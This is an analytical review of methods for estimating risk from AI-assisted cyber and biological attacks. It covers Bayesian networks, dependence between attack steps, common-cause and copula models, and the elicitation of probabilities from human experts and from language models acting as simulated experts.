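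They prefer networks to labels such as high, medium and low because labels are subjective and too coarse to show small changes in AI capability. The criticism is fair, since a risk could double and still be "medium". But the final node in their own example has the states Low, Medium, High and Intolerable. The network would give each state a probability, which makes small changes visible, but someone must still decide where each state begins. Jackson and colleagues accept that society must decide what is intolerable because statistics can't settle it.

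They are only half right that a fault tree's static structure makes it hard to make the updates needed to monitor a changing AI system. An analyst can put new numbers into a fault tree at any time and recalculate it. But a basic fault tree has no rule for how evidence about one step should change the estimates for the others, and a Bayesian network supplies one. The network's arrows also stay fixed until someone redraws them, and it cannot directly represent a loop in which attackers and defenders keep adapting to each other. Modellers can get around this by repeating the nodes for each period of time, but this requires many more values.

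The comparison with Monte Carlo simulation, which draws many random values for every uncertain input to obtain a distribution for the result, is less convincing. Jackson and colleagues write that it typically requires historical data, but the random values can just as well come from distributions that experts supply. Murray and colleagues use such distributions in their cyber models, which combine Monte Carlo simulation with Bayesian networks.

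The Berkeley paper illustrates the proposal with a threshold that is crossed when AI changes attackers' methods so much that defenders cannot keep up or the threat landscape shifts dramatically. It divides this threshold into six areas, including reconnaissance, exploit development and social engineering (manipulating people), and then focuses on phishing. It suggests variables such as the AI's command of language, the credibility of the message, the type of attacker, the detection rate of defences and how quickly defenders adapt. In the example network, the probability that an employee opens a malicious email depends on variables such as the AI's command of language and the quality of email filtering.

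This network is an illustration and hasn't been calibrated, so it can't provide a risk estimate. Its outcome is also an early step in an attack, so estimating expected harm would take further nodes. Jackson and colleagues describe their own small networks as "toy" models and acknowledge that no standard method exists for turning test results into probabilities. For instance, they cite a 2024 study in which the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 97.25% of phishing messages with no false alarms. A modeller couldn't use that figure directly in the node for the detection rate of defences, because they would also need to know how many organisations use such a detector and how well it works against attackers who try to evade it.

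For checking a finished network, Jackson and colleagues turn to a framework by Pitchforth and Mengersen (2013) and adapt five of its seven tests as examples:

| Test | Question for a cyber network |
|---|---|
| Nomological validity | Does the structure match established models of cyberattacks? |
| Face validity | Do experts agree that it appears to measure what it should? |
| Content validity | Does it cover the whole threshold, or are important variables missing? |
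| Concurrent validity | Do its results agree with other measures, such as red-teaming (simulated attacks by testers)? |
| Predictive validity | Given the earlier data, does it correctly predict new incidents? |

A network could pass the first three tests with every probability wrong by a factor of ten, since they mostly concern its structure and coverage. Concurrent validity concerns the probabilities, but agreement with red-teaming results proves little if the modeller has already used those results to set them. Predictive validity is the most demanding test and the slowest. Jackson and colleagues suggest using incidents such as a Chinese state-sponsored spying campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, in which AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work. Suppose one network had given such a campaign a 20% chance that year and another 60%. The campaign favours the second network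 by a factor of only three, so it would take many incidents to show which network has good probabilities. For catastrophic attacks, waiting for that many incidents would defeat the purpose of the model.

### Do networks cope with scarce data?

Jackson and colleagues claim that Bayesian networks can handle scarce data "while still producing meaningful results". They point to ecology, shipping and the chemical industry, where researchers have built networks for events with few or no records. Fitting a statistical model requires data on past catastrophes, but anyone who understands how an attack works can draw a network's nodes and arrows without such data. Drawing them is useful in itself, because it forces people to state what would have to happen for an attack to succeed. But the tables still have to be filled in, and where there are no data the numbers come from judgement, usually through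 structured interviews with experts.

The Berkeley paper describes a way to combine expert estimates with observed data. The modeller treats an expert's estimate as if it came from an imaginary set of observations, with a larger set for a more confident expert. An expert who puts a step's probability at 0.3 with a weight of 10 is treated as having seen 3 successes in 10 attempts. If researchers then observe 20 real attempts with 2 successes, the combined estimate is (3 + 2) / (10 + 20) ≈ 0.17. With a weight of 100, it is (30 + 2) / (100 + 20) ≈ 0.27. With no real attempts, the estimate stays at the expert's 0.3 whatever the weight.

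Splitting a problem into parts, as both attack trees and Bayesian networks do, helps when data exist for some of the parts. There may be good records of how often employees open suspicious emails even if no AI-assisted catastrophe has ever happened. A Bayesian network adds the ability to carry evidence from one node to another, but how much the evidence changes the result depends on the probability tables, which may themselves be guesses. In the example of the AI test, the pass rates of 90% and 20% determined how far a pass raised the risk. If weak models passed 80% of the time instead of 20%, a pass would raise the attack's probability of success only from 0.18 to about 0.19.

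Jackson and colleagues concede that there may be too little data to fill in a complex network well enough to judge a threshold. They also warn that security companies may exaggerate threats such as phishing in their reports to increase demand. Participants in the later workshop doubted that the available data justified extra complexity, and worried that detailed models could seem more accurate than they are. These concerns favour small networks for now, with arrows only where a dependence is likely to change the answer.

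A network filled with guesses can still help show which guesses affect the result most. In the three-step example, changing the probability of strong AI help from 0.2 to 0.8 raises the attack's probability of success from about 0.09 to 0.27. Changing the success rate of the first step under weak help from 0.2 to 0.3 raises that probability only from 0.18 to 0.186. A researcher with money for one study should therefore find out how many attackers have strong AI help before measuring the first step under weak help more precisely.

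## Dependence between steps

Two steps of an attack are dependent if success at one changes the chance of success at the other. The chain rule allows for this, because every probability after the first is conditional on success at all the earlier steps. But modellers often have only a separate success rate for each step, and multiplying those rates is valid only if the steps are independent. Jackson and colleagues consider that assumption "rarely justified" in AI risk models.

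Dependence has three main sources. Attackers differ in skill and resources, so those who get through one step are more likely to get through the next. One AI system can help with many steps. The result of a step, such as a stolen password or an alarmed security team, can make later steps easier or harder.

### Differences between attackers

Suppose half of all attackers pass each of five steps with probability 0.9, and the other half pass each step with probability 0.1. The average success rate at every step is 0.5, and multiplying the averages gives 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.031. But no attacker in this example actually has a 0.5 chance at any step. The correct method is to calculate the whole chain for each group and then average:

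P(success) = 0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.295

The true rate is more than nine times the product of the averages. The chain rule gives the same 0.295, provided the modeller uses the right conditional probabilities. They are in the last column below, for 100,000 attackers who each make one attempt:

| Step | Strong attackers who pass | Weak attackers who pass | Success rate among those who reach the step |
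|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45,000 | 5,000 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 40,500 | 500 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 36,450 | 50 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 32,805 | 5 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 29,524 | 1 | 0.90 |

The success rate rises because weak attackers drop out, not because the later steps are easier than step 1. By step 3, almost 99% of those still trying are strong. A researcher who tested a fresh sample of attackers on step 4 alone would correctly report a success rate of 0.5, but it would be a mistake to use that figure in the chain.

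Ignoring these differences can also exaggerate uplift. Suppose AI makes every weak attacker as capable as a strong one. The average success rate at each step rises from 0.5 to 0.9, so the product of the averages rises from 0.031 to 0.59, an apparent 19-fold uplift. The true rate only doubles, from 0.295 to 0.59, because the AI has doubled the number of strong attackers. If the AI only raises the weak attackers' success rate from 0.1 to 0.5 at each step, the true rate increases by about 5%, while the product of the averages increases more than fivefold. In both cases, multiplying averages underestimates the baseline risk and greatly overestimates the uplift.

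### AI as a common cause

AI would make steps dependent even if all attackers were equally skilled. Jackson and colleagues expect an AI model's capabilities to rise together, so that a model useful for creating malware is probably also useful for evading detection. In the earlier three-step example, where AI help was either strong or weak, this dependence raised the probability of success from 0.12 to 0.18.

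The risk of a very bad year also depends on whether the help varies between attackers or is the same for everyone. If half of 1,000 attempts have strong help and half have weak help, about 180 succeed. If all the attackers use the same AI system, and its help is equally likely to be strong or weak, either about 336 attempts succeed or about 24 do. The expected number is still 180, so expected harm is unchanged, but the chance of a very bad year is much higher. A regulator who wants to limit that chance needs to know which case applies.

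A common cause can also help defenders. If a safeguard turned strong help into weak help, the success rate would fall from 0.6 to 0.2 for the first step, a factor of three, and from 0.336 to 0.024 for the whole attack, a factor of 14, because the safeguard affects all three steps. Testing the safeguard on only one step would greatly understate its value.

### When one step changes the next

Murray and colleagues describe several ways the result of one step of a cyberattack affects other steps. Good reconnaissance helps an attacker tailor phishing messages to their targets. An attacker who has found a way to move from one machine to another can often use it again. One step can also hinder another, as when an attacker gets into a network but leaves traces that make it harder to stay hidden.

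Their models record each step only as a success or a failure, so a success that leaves traces is treated the same as one that goes unnoticed. They list this as a limitation, and it can noticeably change the estimated probability that an attack succeeds. Suppose half of successful entries go unnoticed and half leave traces. Two more steps follow, and the attacker passes each with probability 0.8 after an unnoticed entry and 0.2 after one that left traces. Each of these steps succeeds half the time on average, so multiplying the averages gives 0.25 for the pair. The true probability is 0.5 × 0.8² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.34.

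A Markov chain can represent this kind of dependence as moves between states, where the chance of each move depends only on the current state. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, suggests states such as normal operation, partial failure and major failure for a business process that uses AI. For an attack, a modeller could split "entry succeeded" into "entered unnoticed" and "entered but left traces". The method works only if the states include everything that affects the later steps.

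### Opposite effects on AND and OR gates

Positive dependence means that success at one step makes success at another more likely. It raises the value of an AND gate and lowers the value of an OR gate. For two branches this follows from a rule that holds whether or not they are independent:

P(at least one succeeds) = p₁ + p₂ − P(both succeed)

When the success rates p₁ and p₂ are fixed, dependence that raises the chance of passing both steps lowers the chance of passing at least one by the same amount. With the strong and weak attackers above, an attacker passes two given steps with probability 0.41, compared with 0.25 under independence. If the two steps were alternative routes, the chance that at least one works would be 0.59, compared with 0.75 under independence. A backup route adds less to the chance of success when most attackers who fail at the first route would also fail at the second.

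Many attack trees contain both kinds of gate, so assuming independence can make the result too high or too low. If the attackers can enter by either of two routes and must then pass one further step of the same kind, the true probability is 0.455, but assuming independence gives 0.375. If everyone instead passes the further step 95% of the time, regardless of skill, the true probability is 0.56, but assuming independence gives 0.71. Negative dependence has the opposite effects, lowering AND results and raising OR results.

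### Bounds when the dependence is unknown

A modeller who knows each step's success rate but nothing about how the steps depend on one another can still put limits on the answer. Mathematicians call these limits the Fréchet bounds:

AND: at least p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ − (n − 1), or 0 if that is negative, and at most the smallest p

OR: at least the largest p, and at most p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ, or 1 if that is greater than 1

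| Success rates | AND, if independent | AND, bounds | OR, if independent | OR, bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and 0.2 | 0.06 | 0 to 0.2 | 0.44 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| Five of 0.5 | 0.031 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.5 to 1 |
| Five of 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.5 to 0.9 | Almost 1 | 0.9 to 1 |

An attack that needs every step can't succeed more often than its least likely step does. For given step success rates, it succeeds least often when no attempt would fail at more than one step. In that case, if each of five steps fails 10% of the time, half of all attempts succeed.

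If five steps each have a 0.5 probability of success, the probability that all five succeed can be anywhere from 0 to 0.5, which is too wide a range to be very useful. The modeller can narrow it if the steps are dependent only because of something that helps at every step, such as general skill. Assuming independence then gives the lowest possible value for an AND gate, so the range becomes 0.031 to 0.5. The upper bound is still 16 times the lower bound, but the modeller now knows that the independent figure is a minimum and therefore a poor central estimate.

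The upper bound is often more useful. If only 1% of attackers could pass some required step, at most 1% can succeed. An argument that AI risk is low because one step remains very hard therefore holds however dependent the steps are, provided the 1% estimate is right and attackers cannot bypass that step.

In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues mention formal methods that carry ranges of probabilities through a whole model. They chose Bayesian networks instead, with a probability distribution for each uncertain input, and note that calculations with ranges can require a lot of computing. For a single AND or OR gate, though, the bounds take one line of arithmetic, so a modeller could easily report them beside the main estimate.

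### The previous-step shortcut

Murray and colleagues asked their experts to assume success only at the previous step, not at all the earlier ones. They argue that this shortcut gives the same overall result because every step in their models is necessary, so an attack that fails at any step fails overall.

This argument is not enough. If every step is necessary, a failure at step 1 ends the attack. But that doesn't tell us whether an attacker who passes step 1 is more likely to pass step 3, and this is what the shortcut leaves out. Suppose steps 1 and 3 require the same specialist knowledge, so that an attacker either passes both or fails both. Step 2 is independent of them, and each step has a success rate of 0.5. All three are necessary. The chain rule gives:

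P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1 and 2) = 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.25

The shortcut replaces the last factor with P(3 | 2). Success at step 2 reveals nothing about the specialist knowledge, so this is 0.5:

P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 2) = 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125

The shortcut therefore gives half the true probability. It is more accurate in the example with strong and weak attackers, where an attacker who passes one step has a 0.82 chance of passing the next. There it gives 0.5 × 0.82⁴ ≈ 0.226, which is about a quarter below the true 0.295 but much closer than the 0.031 from multiplying averages.

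The shortcut becomes exact if "step 2 succeeded" means that the attack has passed both steps 1 and 2. An attacker without the specialist knowledge then never counts as succeeding at step 2, because the attack ends at step 1. The probability of step 3 given success at step 2 becomes 1, and the answer is 0.25 again.

The accuracy of the estimates depends on how the experts understood the question. The methodology paper describes the estimates as conditional on the success of "previous steps", which suggests all earlier steps. But the cyber paper writes the condition as success at the previous tactic alone. Attackers can also repeat tactics and change their order, so an expert could reasonably think only about the tactic named in the question. A safer wording would be: "Of the attacks that have succeeded at every step listed so far, what share would also succeed at this one?"

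Even with that wording, the expert has to remember that the attackers who are left are not typical. An expert who pictures the same average attacker at every step will answer 0.5 five times, for a product of 0.031.

### Ways to model the dependence

The most direct way to account for differences in skill is to build a separate model for each type of attacker. Murray and colleagues do this in part, with nine models that each specify a type of target and a level of attacker, on a scale from amateur hackers to the most capable states. The method requires separate probabilities for each type of attacker and an estimate of how many attacks each type makes. It misses differences within a type, which matter most where success is rare. Suppose a "strong" group with an average success probability of 0.9 per step is really half attackers at 0.95 and half at 0.85. Its success rate over five steps is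 then 0.61 instead of 0.59. If a "weak" group with an average of 0.1 is really half at 0.15 and half at 0.05, its success rate is almost four times the figure calculated from the average, because nearly all of its successes come from the better half.

Murray and colleagues model the dependence that comes from AI by making each step's probability depend on an AI system's score on one of two sets of hacking tests, Cybench and BountyBench. They say that sharing these scores between steps helps to capture the dependence. It does, but only to the extent that the scores measure what the AI can do for an attacker. In the earlier example of the AI test, a pass raised the probability of strong help to 0.82, leaving a 0.18 probability that the help is weak. After a pass, the three steps have average success rates of about 0.53, 0.63 and 0.73. Multiplying these rates gives 0.24, but the correct probability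 that all three steps succeed is 0.28. The shared score also leaves out the skill of the people using the AI, and neither benchmark tests social engineering.

Uncertainty about the benchmark scores, as in a forecast for next year's AI systems, creates another source of dependence. A system that does well on Cybench will probably also do well on BountyBench. Unless the modeller links the two scores, the risk model will treat steps that depend on different benchmarks as independent.

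A hidden variable for the attacker's skill could cover what the benchmarks miss. In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues recommend giving several steps a common parent when they share a cause such as skill. The cyber paper mentions hidden factors as a way to combine several benchmarks, but leaves them for future work. However, nobody observes skill directly, and success rates for separate steps don't show how much it varies. A rate of 0.5 at every step is equally consistent with identical attackers and with a mixture of strong and weak ones.

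Data on the same people attempting two steps would help a great deal. If 41% pass both steps, rather than the 25% expected under independence, the steps are clearly dependent, and the size of the gap shows how strongly. The gap doesn't completely determine the success rate for a longer chain. Suppose 32% of attackers always succeed, 32% always fail and the rest pass each step half the time. This population also passes each step 50% of the time and any two steps 41% of the time, but it completes five steps 33% of the time, compared with 29.5% for the original mixture. These two rates are still much closer to each other than to the 3% that independence implies. Researchers who run trials of individual steps should therefore have some participants attempt more than one.

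### Common-cause models from nuclear safety

Nuclear engineers have a similar problem with backup equipment. A plant may have two pumps so that one can take over if the other fails, but a flood or a faulty design could disable both. The beta factor model is the simplest way to account for this. It assumes that every component in a group fails when the common cause occurs, according to PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a page in an engineering software manual. The modeller attributes a fraction β of each component's failures to that cause. If each pump fails with probability 0.01 and β is 0.1, the common cause disables both with probability 0.001. Including the chance that the pumps fail separately, the probability that both fail is about 0.0011, roughly 11 times the 0.0001 expected if all failures were independent.

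The same idea can apply to an attacker's successes. Suppose each of five steps has a success rate of 0.5, and a fifth of those successes come from a common cause, such as an AI system that can carry out the whole attack. This cause is present in 10% of attempts and guarantees success at every step. In the other 90%, the steps are independent, and each must succeed about 44% of the time to keep its overall rate at 0.5. The chance of completing the attack is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.444⁵ ≈ 0.116, almost four times the 0.031 for fully independent steps.

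The beta factor model requires only one extra number, but it assumes that a common cause affects either all the steps or none, so it can't represent an AI system that helps greatly with two steps and slightly with the rest. O'Connor and Mosleh, in *Extending the Alpha Factor Model for Cause Based Treatment*, describe a more detailed model, one of the most widely adopted, that uses an observed ratio between independent and common-cause failures. Staff at Idaho National Laboratory compile a database of common-cause events from plant failure reports, which analysts for the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, can use to estimate the numbers such models need. AI-assisted attacks have no equivalent records, because attackers don't report their failures.

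### Copulas

A copula is a function that joins the probability distributions of separate variables into one joint distribution. Perrier relies on Sklar's theorem, which states that any joint distribution can be written in this way:

F(x₁, …, xₙ) = C(F₁(x₁), …, Fₙ(xₙ))

Here F₁ to Fₙ are the distributions of the individual variables, and the copula C describes only the dependence between them. A modeller can therefore keep existing estimates for each variable and choose the dependence separately.

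Perrier presents copulas for continuous quantities such as time and cost, and applies them to a three-stage delivery business. Steps that either succeed or fail need something more. One option is to give each attempt a hidden score at every step, with the scores drawn from a bell curve and correlated across steps, and to count a step as a success if its score is above a cut-off. For five steps with a success rate of 0.5 each and a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of scores, the chance of passing all five is exactly 1/6, or about 0.167. It is 0.031 with no correlation and 0.5 with perfect correlation.

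The modeller has to supply the correlations and choose a family of copulas. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) notes that choosing the right family can be difficult. This is a serious problem when modelling catastrophic attacks, because families that give similar probabilities for ordinary outcomes can give very different probabilities for several unlikely successes occurring together.

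A copula also describes dependence without specifying its cause, which is an advantage when the cause is unknown. Murray and colleagues suggest copulas for such cases in their methodology paper, although they left them out of the cyber models for simplicity. A network in which AI help is a parent of several steps can predict what would happen if a safeguard took that help away from attackers, provided its arrows and tables are right, but a copula alone can't. This is a good reason to prefer a common parent in models of AI misuse wherever modellers can identify one.

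Jackson and colleagues warn that modelling dependence may introduce new parameters so uncertain that they defeat the purpose. This is a good argument against estimating a separate correlation for every pair of steps, but a weaker one for assuming independence, because setting the correlation to zero is also a guess. In the example with strong and weak attackers, a modeller who guessed success rates of 0.8 and 0.2 instead of 0.9 and 0.1 would get 0.164, a little over half the true 0.295. Assuming independence gives about a tenth of the true value.

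### Cyber and biological steps in Anterola and colleagues

Anterola and colleagues treat dependence differently in their cyber and biological models. In both, they define each step's probability as conditional on success at all earlier steps, so the product is the exact probability of completing every step, and they don't need to assume that each step depends only on the previous one. But in the cyber model, they do not condition the probabilities on the attacker's tier, and they acknowledge neglecting correlation between steps.

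These statements are hard to reconcile. If the probabilities really are conditional on all earlier successes, they already include the correlation and the formula is exact, so any neglect must lie in the numbers. For the middle of their five attacker tiers, Anterola and colleagues copied the numbers step by step from Murray and colleagues' model of ransomware attacks on small businesses. Each probability in that model is conditional only on the previous step, so the copied numbers only approximate the ones the formula requires.

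The damage is limited because this product, about 0.084, is only an illustration. The main estimate for that tier relies on how often AI systems complete an entire simulated attack. That success rate includes any dependence between steps, at least for the AI system and network tested.

Anterola and colleagues add up the harm from different types of cyberattack as if the types were separate, although passwords stolen in one attack can make another possible. Adding expected harms is correct even when attacks are dependent, unlike multiplying the success rates of dependent steps. But the model may count the same loss under two types of attack, or leave out the extra attacks that the stolen passwords allow. Anterola and colleagues suggest that a more mature model should use an attack tree or a causal graph to represent these connections.

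For biological attacks, Anterola and colleagues condition their probability estimates on the attacker's tier. A team that has succeeded at one laboratory step is more likely to succeed at the next, since both use the same practical skill. Anterola and colleagues argue that their conditional probabilities account for this correlation, but later concede that experts may disagree about whether estimates obtained this way capture it.

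That doubt is reasonable. Their lowest biological tier is novices with a basic scientific education, which could include people with a lot of laboratory practice and people with none. Because success is unlikely for this tier, differences within it could change the answer several-fold, as they did for the weak group above. Conditioning each step on all earlier ones would correct for this if experts could judge which novices would remain after each step. Nobody has tested whether they can, because Anterola and colleagues do not yet have expert estimates of how much AI helps at each biological step.

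## Obtaining the probabilities from experts

There is no data on how often attacks succeed with AI systems that don't exist yet, so modellers obtain most of the AI-assisted probabilities through expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting probability estimates from experts. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* lists three possible sources of estimates: subject specialists, people with a good forecasting record, and language models that simulate experts. Murray and colleagues used all three for their cyber models. Specialists estimated the probabilities for one type of attack in a discussion led by experienced forecasters, and a language model supplied the estimates for the other eight types.

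### The Delphi method and the IDEA protocol

*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) describes the Delphi method, which researchers at RAND, a US research institute, developed in the 1950s. Each expert reads the same briefing and independently gives estimates with written reasons. A facilitator circulates an anonymous summary of the answers and arguments, and the experts revise their answers over further rounds until the estimates converge. Three rounds typically take three to four months. A risk assessment of five US nuclear plants needed several hundred experts and several years.

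Murray and colleagues used a modified version called IDEA (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate). The experts make their own estimates, discuss them as a group, and then revise them individually. The organisers combine the revised estimates mathematically. The discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence. The experts don't have to agree, which suits risk modelling because pressure to agree would hide uncertainty that the model should include.

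### From a question to a probability curve

Suppose an expert is considering whether a criminal group will succeed in creating malware. The expert learns that the baseline chance is 25% and sees one task from Cybench, one of the two sets of hacking tests in the cyber models. The expert then estimates how likely the group would be to succeed with full access to an AI model if this were the hardest task the model could solve. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues define "hardest" to mean that the model solves this task and easier ones more than nine times out of ten, and mostly fails at harder ones. They encourage experts to consider what else such a model could probably do, rather than whether the task resembles real malware.

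The expert then gives four numbers: a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two. Research on the IDEA protocol suggests that letting experts choose their own confidence level reduces overconfidence. After the group discussion, the expert can change any of the four numbers.

Suppose an expert's final answer is a best guess of 40%, bounds of 25% and 60%, and 80% confidence. The modeller turns this into a beta distribution, a flexible curve that only covers values between 0 and 1. A beta curve with parameters 5 and 7 peaks at exactly 0.40 and has 79% of its area between 0.25 and 0.60, so it fits this answer closely. Its mean is 5/12, or about 0.417, which is slightly above the best guess because the expert left more room for high values than for low ones.

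Quantities such as the number of attackers have no natural upper limit, so Murray and colleagues use a PERT distribution for them. This is a beta curve stretched between a minimum a and a maximum b, with its peak at m and a mean of:

mean = (a + 4m + b) / 6

The modeller chooses a and b so that the curve matches the expert's bounds and confidence. If the fitted curve for the number of attackers runs from 10 to 110 with its peak at 30, the mean is (10 + 4 × 30 + 110) / 6 = 40. Experts find it easiest to report the most likely value, but expected harm depends on means. If three independent factors all had curves of this shape, multiplying their most likely values would give only 42% of the product of their means.

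The curves represent an expert's uncertainty about an average. For example, a curve for harm per attack shows what the average loss might be, not how much losses vary between victims. Murray and colleagues warn that this approach probably understates the risk when a few catastrophic attacks cause much of the harm, because experts find it hard to allow for such attacks when estimating an average.

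### A pilot with one benchmark and one step

In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) first tried the approach on the malware step alone. The scenario was an attack on a large company, and professional forecasters had supplied the 25% baseline. The researchers invited 20 experts to a two-hour online workshop, and seven answered every question. The experts considered five Cybench tasks, which had taken the fastest human teams between 7 minutes and five and a half hours. For each task, they had 15 minutes to read the material, make an estimate, discuss it in one of two groups and revise it.

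The experts thought that the AI models of the time would raise the chance of success from 25% to 30–35%, and that a model that could solve all of Cybench would raise it to 40–65%. But the researchers had to discard the answers of two experts who had misunderstood the question. Lorenz and Fritz also calculate that the two groups' average estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points across the five tasks, more than the estimated effect of the models of the time. The pilot showed that experts expect more capable AI to help more, but it couldn't reliably measure how much more.

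### Nine experts and one ransomware scenario

For the main study, Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The nine estimated the factors for one scenario, in which a moderately capable criminal group attacks a small business with ransomware (malware that locks a victim's data until the victim pays). In each round, each expert made 50 estimates of four numbers each, or 200 numbers in total. SaferAI, which led the work, reports in its post *Quantitative AI risk assessment* that estimating this one scenario cost $10,000 and took eight weeks. Lorenz and Fritz later examined the experts' worksheets and found that 13% of the boxes for reasons were empty. The gaps are understandable with so many questions, but they make some of the numbers hard to check.

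The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. For quantities, the disagreement also grew as the benchmark tasks became harder. Some of the disagreement probably reflects real uncertainty about what very capable AI would change. But probabilities can't go above 1, which leaves experts less room to disagree. The smaller spread therefore doesn't show that they understood the questions about probabilities better. One expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline, apparently without noticing it. Another gave the same estimate for every level of AI capability.

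Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts were less sure of their estimates when they disagreed with the group. For each expert, they calculated the correlation between the width of the plausible range and the distance of the best guess from the group's average. The correlations ranged from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38, so some experts were about as sure of their estimates when they disagreed with the group as when they agreed.

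This is a reason for concern about the stated ranges, but it doesn't measure accuracy. The whole group could be wrong, and an expert with better evidence would be right to stay confident. The check also uses only the width of the range and ignores the confidence the expert attached to it. An expert who gave a narrow range with 60% confidence and a wide one with 95% confidence may have been equally unsure both times.

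### Combining the experts' answers

Murray and colleagues combine the nine experts' answers using a Monte Carlo simulation in which the choice of expert is one of the uncertain inputs. In each run, they pick one expert at random, with each equally likely to be chosen, draw a value for every factor from that expert's curves, and calculate the expected harm. They then collect the results of many runs into one distribution. A more obvious method would be to average the experts' answers for each factor and multiply the averages.

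Sampling this way keeps each expert's answers together. Suppose expert A expects 10 attackers with a 5% chance of success, and expert B expects 50 attackers with a 25% chance. If each attacker makes one attempt, A expects 0.5 successful attacks and B expects 12.5, so the average is 6.5. Averaging each factor first would give 30 × 0.15 = 4.5, which is too low because it includes combinations neither expert believes in, such as A's number of attackers with B's success rate. Averaging first can also give an estimate that is too high. If A expected 50 attackers and B expected 10, with the same success rates, both would expect 2.5 successful attacks, but averaging first would still give 4.5.

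One extreme expert can greatly change the pooled mean. If eight experts think AI would double the harm and one thinks AI would multiply it by 50, the mean is 7.3 but the median is 2. In the ransomware study, the mean total risk was higher than the middle half of the results, so a minority of high values had a lot of influence. Those values may be right, and leaving them out would be hard to justify. But readers should see each expert's total as well as the pooled figure, because from a mean of 7.3 alone they would infer a moderate consensus that doesn't exist.

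### Checking experts against a laboratory trial

Nobody can check most of these estimates, because nobody can run a realistic trial of, say, a state's hackers attacking a defended target. One exception is in biology, where Active Site, a non-profit, ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices had eight weeks to complete basic laboratory tasks. Half had only the internet, and the others also had mid-2025 AI models. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report what 77 people predicted before the results came out. The group consisted of 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

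| | Success with internet only | Success with AI as well | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The difference between the two groups of novices was small enough to be due to chance. Most forecasters had expected AI to help a lot, and most had overestimated how many novices would succeed without it.

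Parry and colleagues emphasise that superforecasters came closest to the actual success rates and virologists did worst, though they caution that the groups were small. But a risk model also needs an estimate of the uplift from AI, and the superforecasters predicted that no better than the virologists did. The superforecasters' median forecasts implied that AI would double the success rate, while the virologists' implied an increase of only a third. These figures are approximate because they are ratios of medians. The results give some support to using forecasters alongside specialists, but not to replacing the specialists.

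The trial suggests that experts can be wrong by a factor of two or more about a single, clearly defined step, and that close agreement among them is weak evidence of accuracy. It does not show that experts always exaggerate what AI can do. The trial tested models from mid-2025, and many forecasters have since underestimated how quickly benchmark scores would rise.

### Language models as simulated experts

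Using human panels for all nine scenarios would have taken far more expert time than Murray and colleagues could get, so for the other eight they asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different cybersecurity specialists, each with a detailed background. The model analysed the benchmark task, made an estimate, checked it for overconfidence and gave a final answer with reasons. The researchers used only one round because a second had made little difference in early tests. One human expert then reviewed all the results for implausible values.

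They also ran the simulated panel on the ransomware scenario to compare it with the human one. For probabilities, the simulated estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. For quantities, the simulated estimates were often lower, by up to 70%. The simulated experts also disagreed with each other less than the human experts did, perhaps because one model simulating five people can't produce five independent opinions.

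The close match on probabilities is encouraging, but both panels saw the same baseline values. Two panels that make modest changes to the same starting number will agree fairly well even if neither knows much about the effect of AI. The match would be more convincing if the panels had also agreed on the size of the changes.

The simulated experts sometimes gave a lower risk estimate for a more capable AI than for a weaker one. Under the question's assumptions, the more capable AI can do everything the weaker one can, so its risk should be at least as high. One explanation is that the language model based its estimates on how relevant each task was to the attack step and did not account for the broader abilities the task implied. Human experts mostly avoided this mistake, but they saw all five tasks together, which may have encouraged them to give rising estimates.

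### Later tests of simulated experts

Lorenz and Fritz tested simulated panels on questions with known answers. They hid the benchmark score of one AI system, gave the panel the scores of the others, and asked it to estimate the missing one. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points when the average of the other systems was used as the estimate. This shows that language models can use evidence sensibly, but the task is much easier than the one in a risk model, where the panel has to infer the behaviour of criminals from a benchmark score.

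They also reran the ransomware study with both models. The run with GPT-5.1 took 11 minutes and cost about $11. On probabilities, the simulated panels again stayed close to the human experts. On quantities, the two models differed greatly from each other. The estimates for the most capable level of AI were:

| | Baseline | Human median | GPT-5.1 median | Claude Opus 4.1 median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
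| Attackers | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
| Product: attempts per year | 2,000 | 12,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 |

Multiplying the medians gives a rough total rise in attacks of about fourfold with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and almost eightyfold with the other model, so the low estimates are not a general property of language models. In the first round, switching the underlying model altered the estimates twice as much as switching the imaginary expert did. A panel of several language models would probably show the uncertainty better than one model playing five characters.

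One large disagreement came from an ambiguous question. According to the worksheet, 30% of victims pay a ransom, and those who pay give $550,000 on average. The question about the size of the ransom could refer to the average among victims who pay, $550,000, or the average over all successful attacks, 0.3 × $550,000 = $165,000. The human experts used the first meaning, as intended, but four of the five simulated experts on each panel used the second. After Lorenz and Fritz clarified the wording, all the simulated experts started near $550,000.

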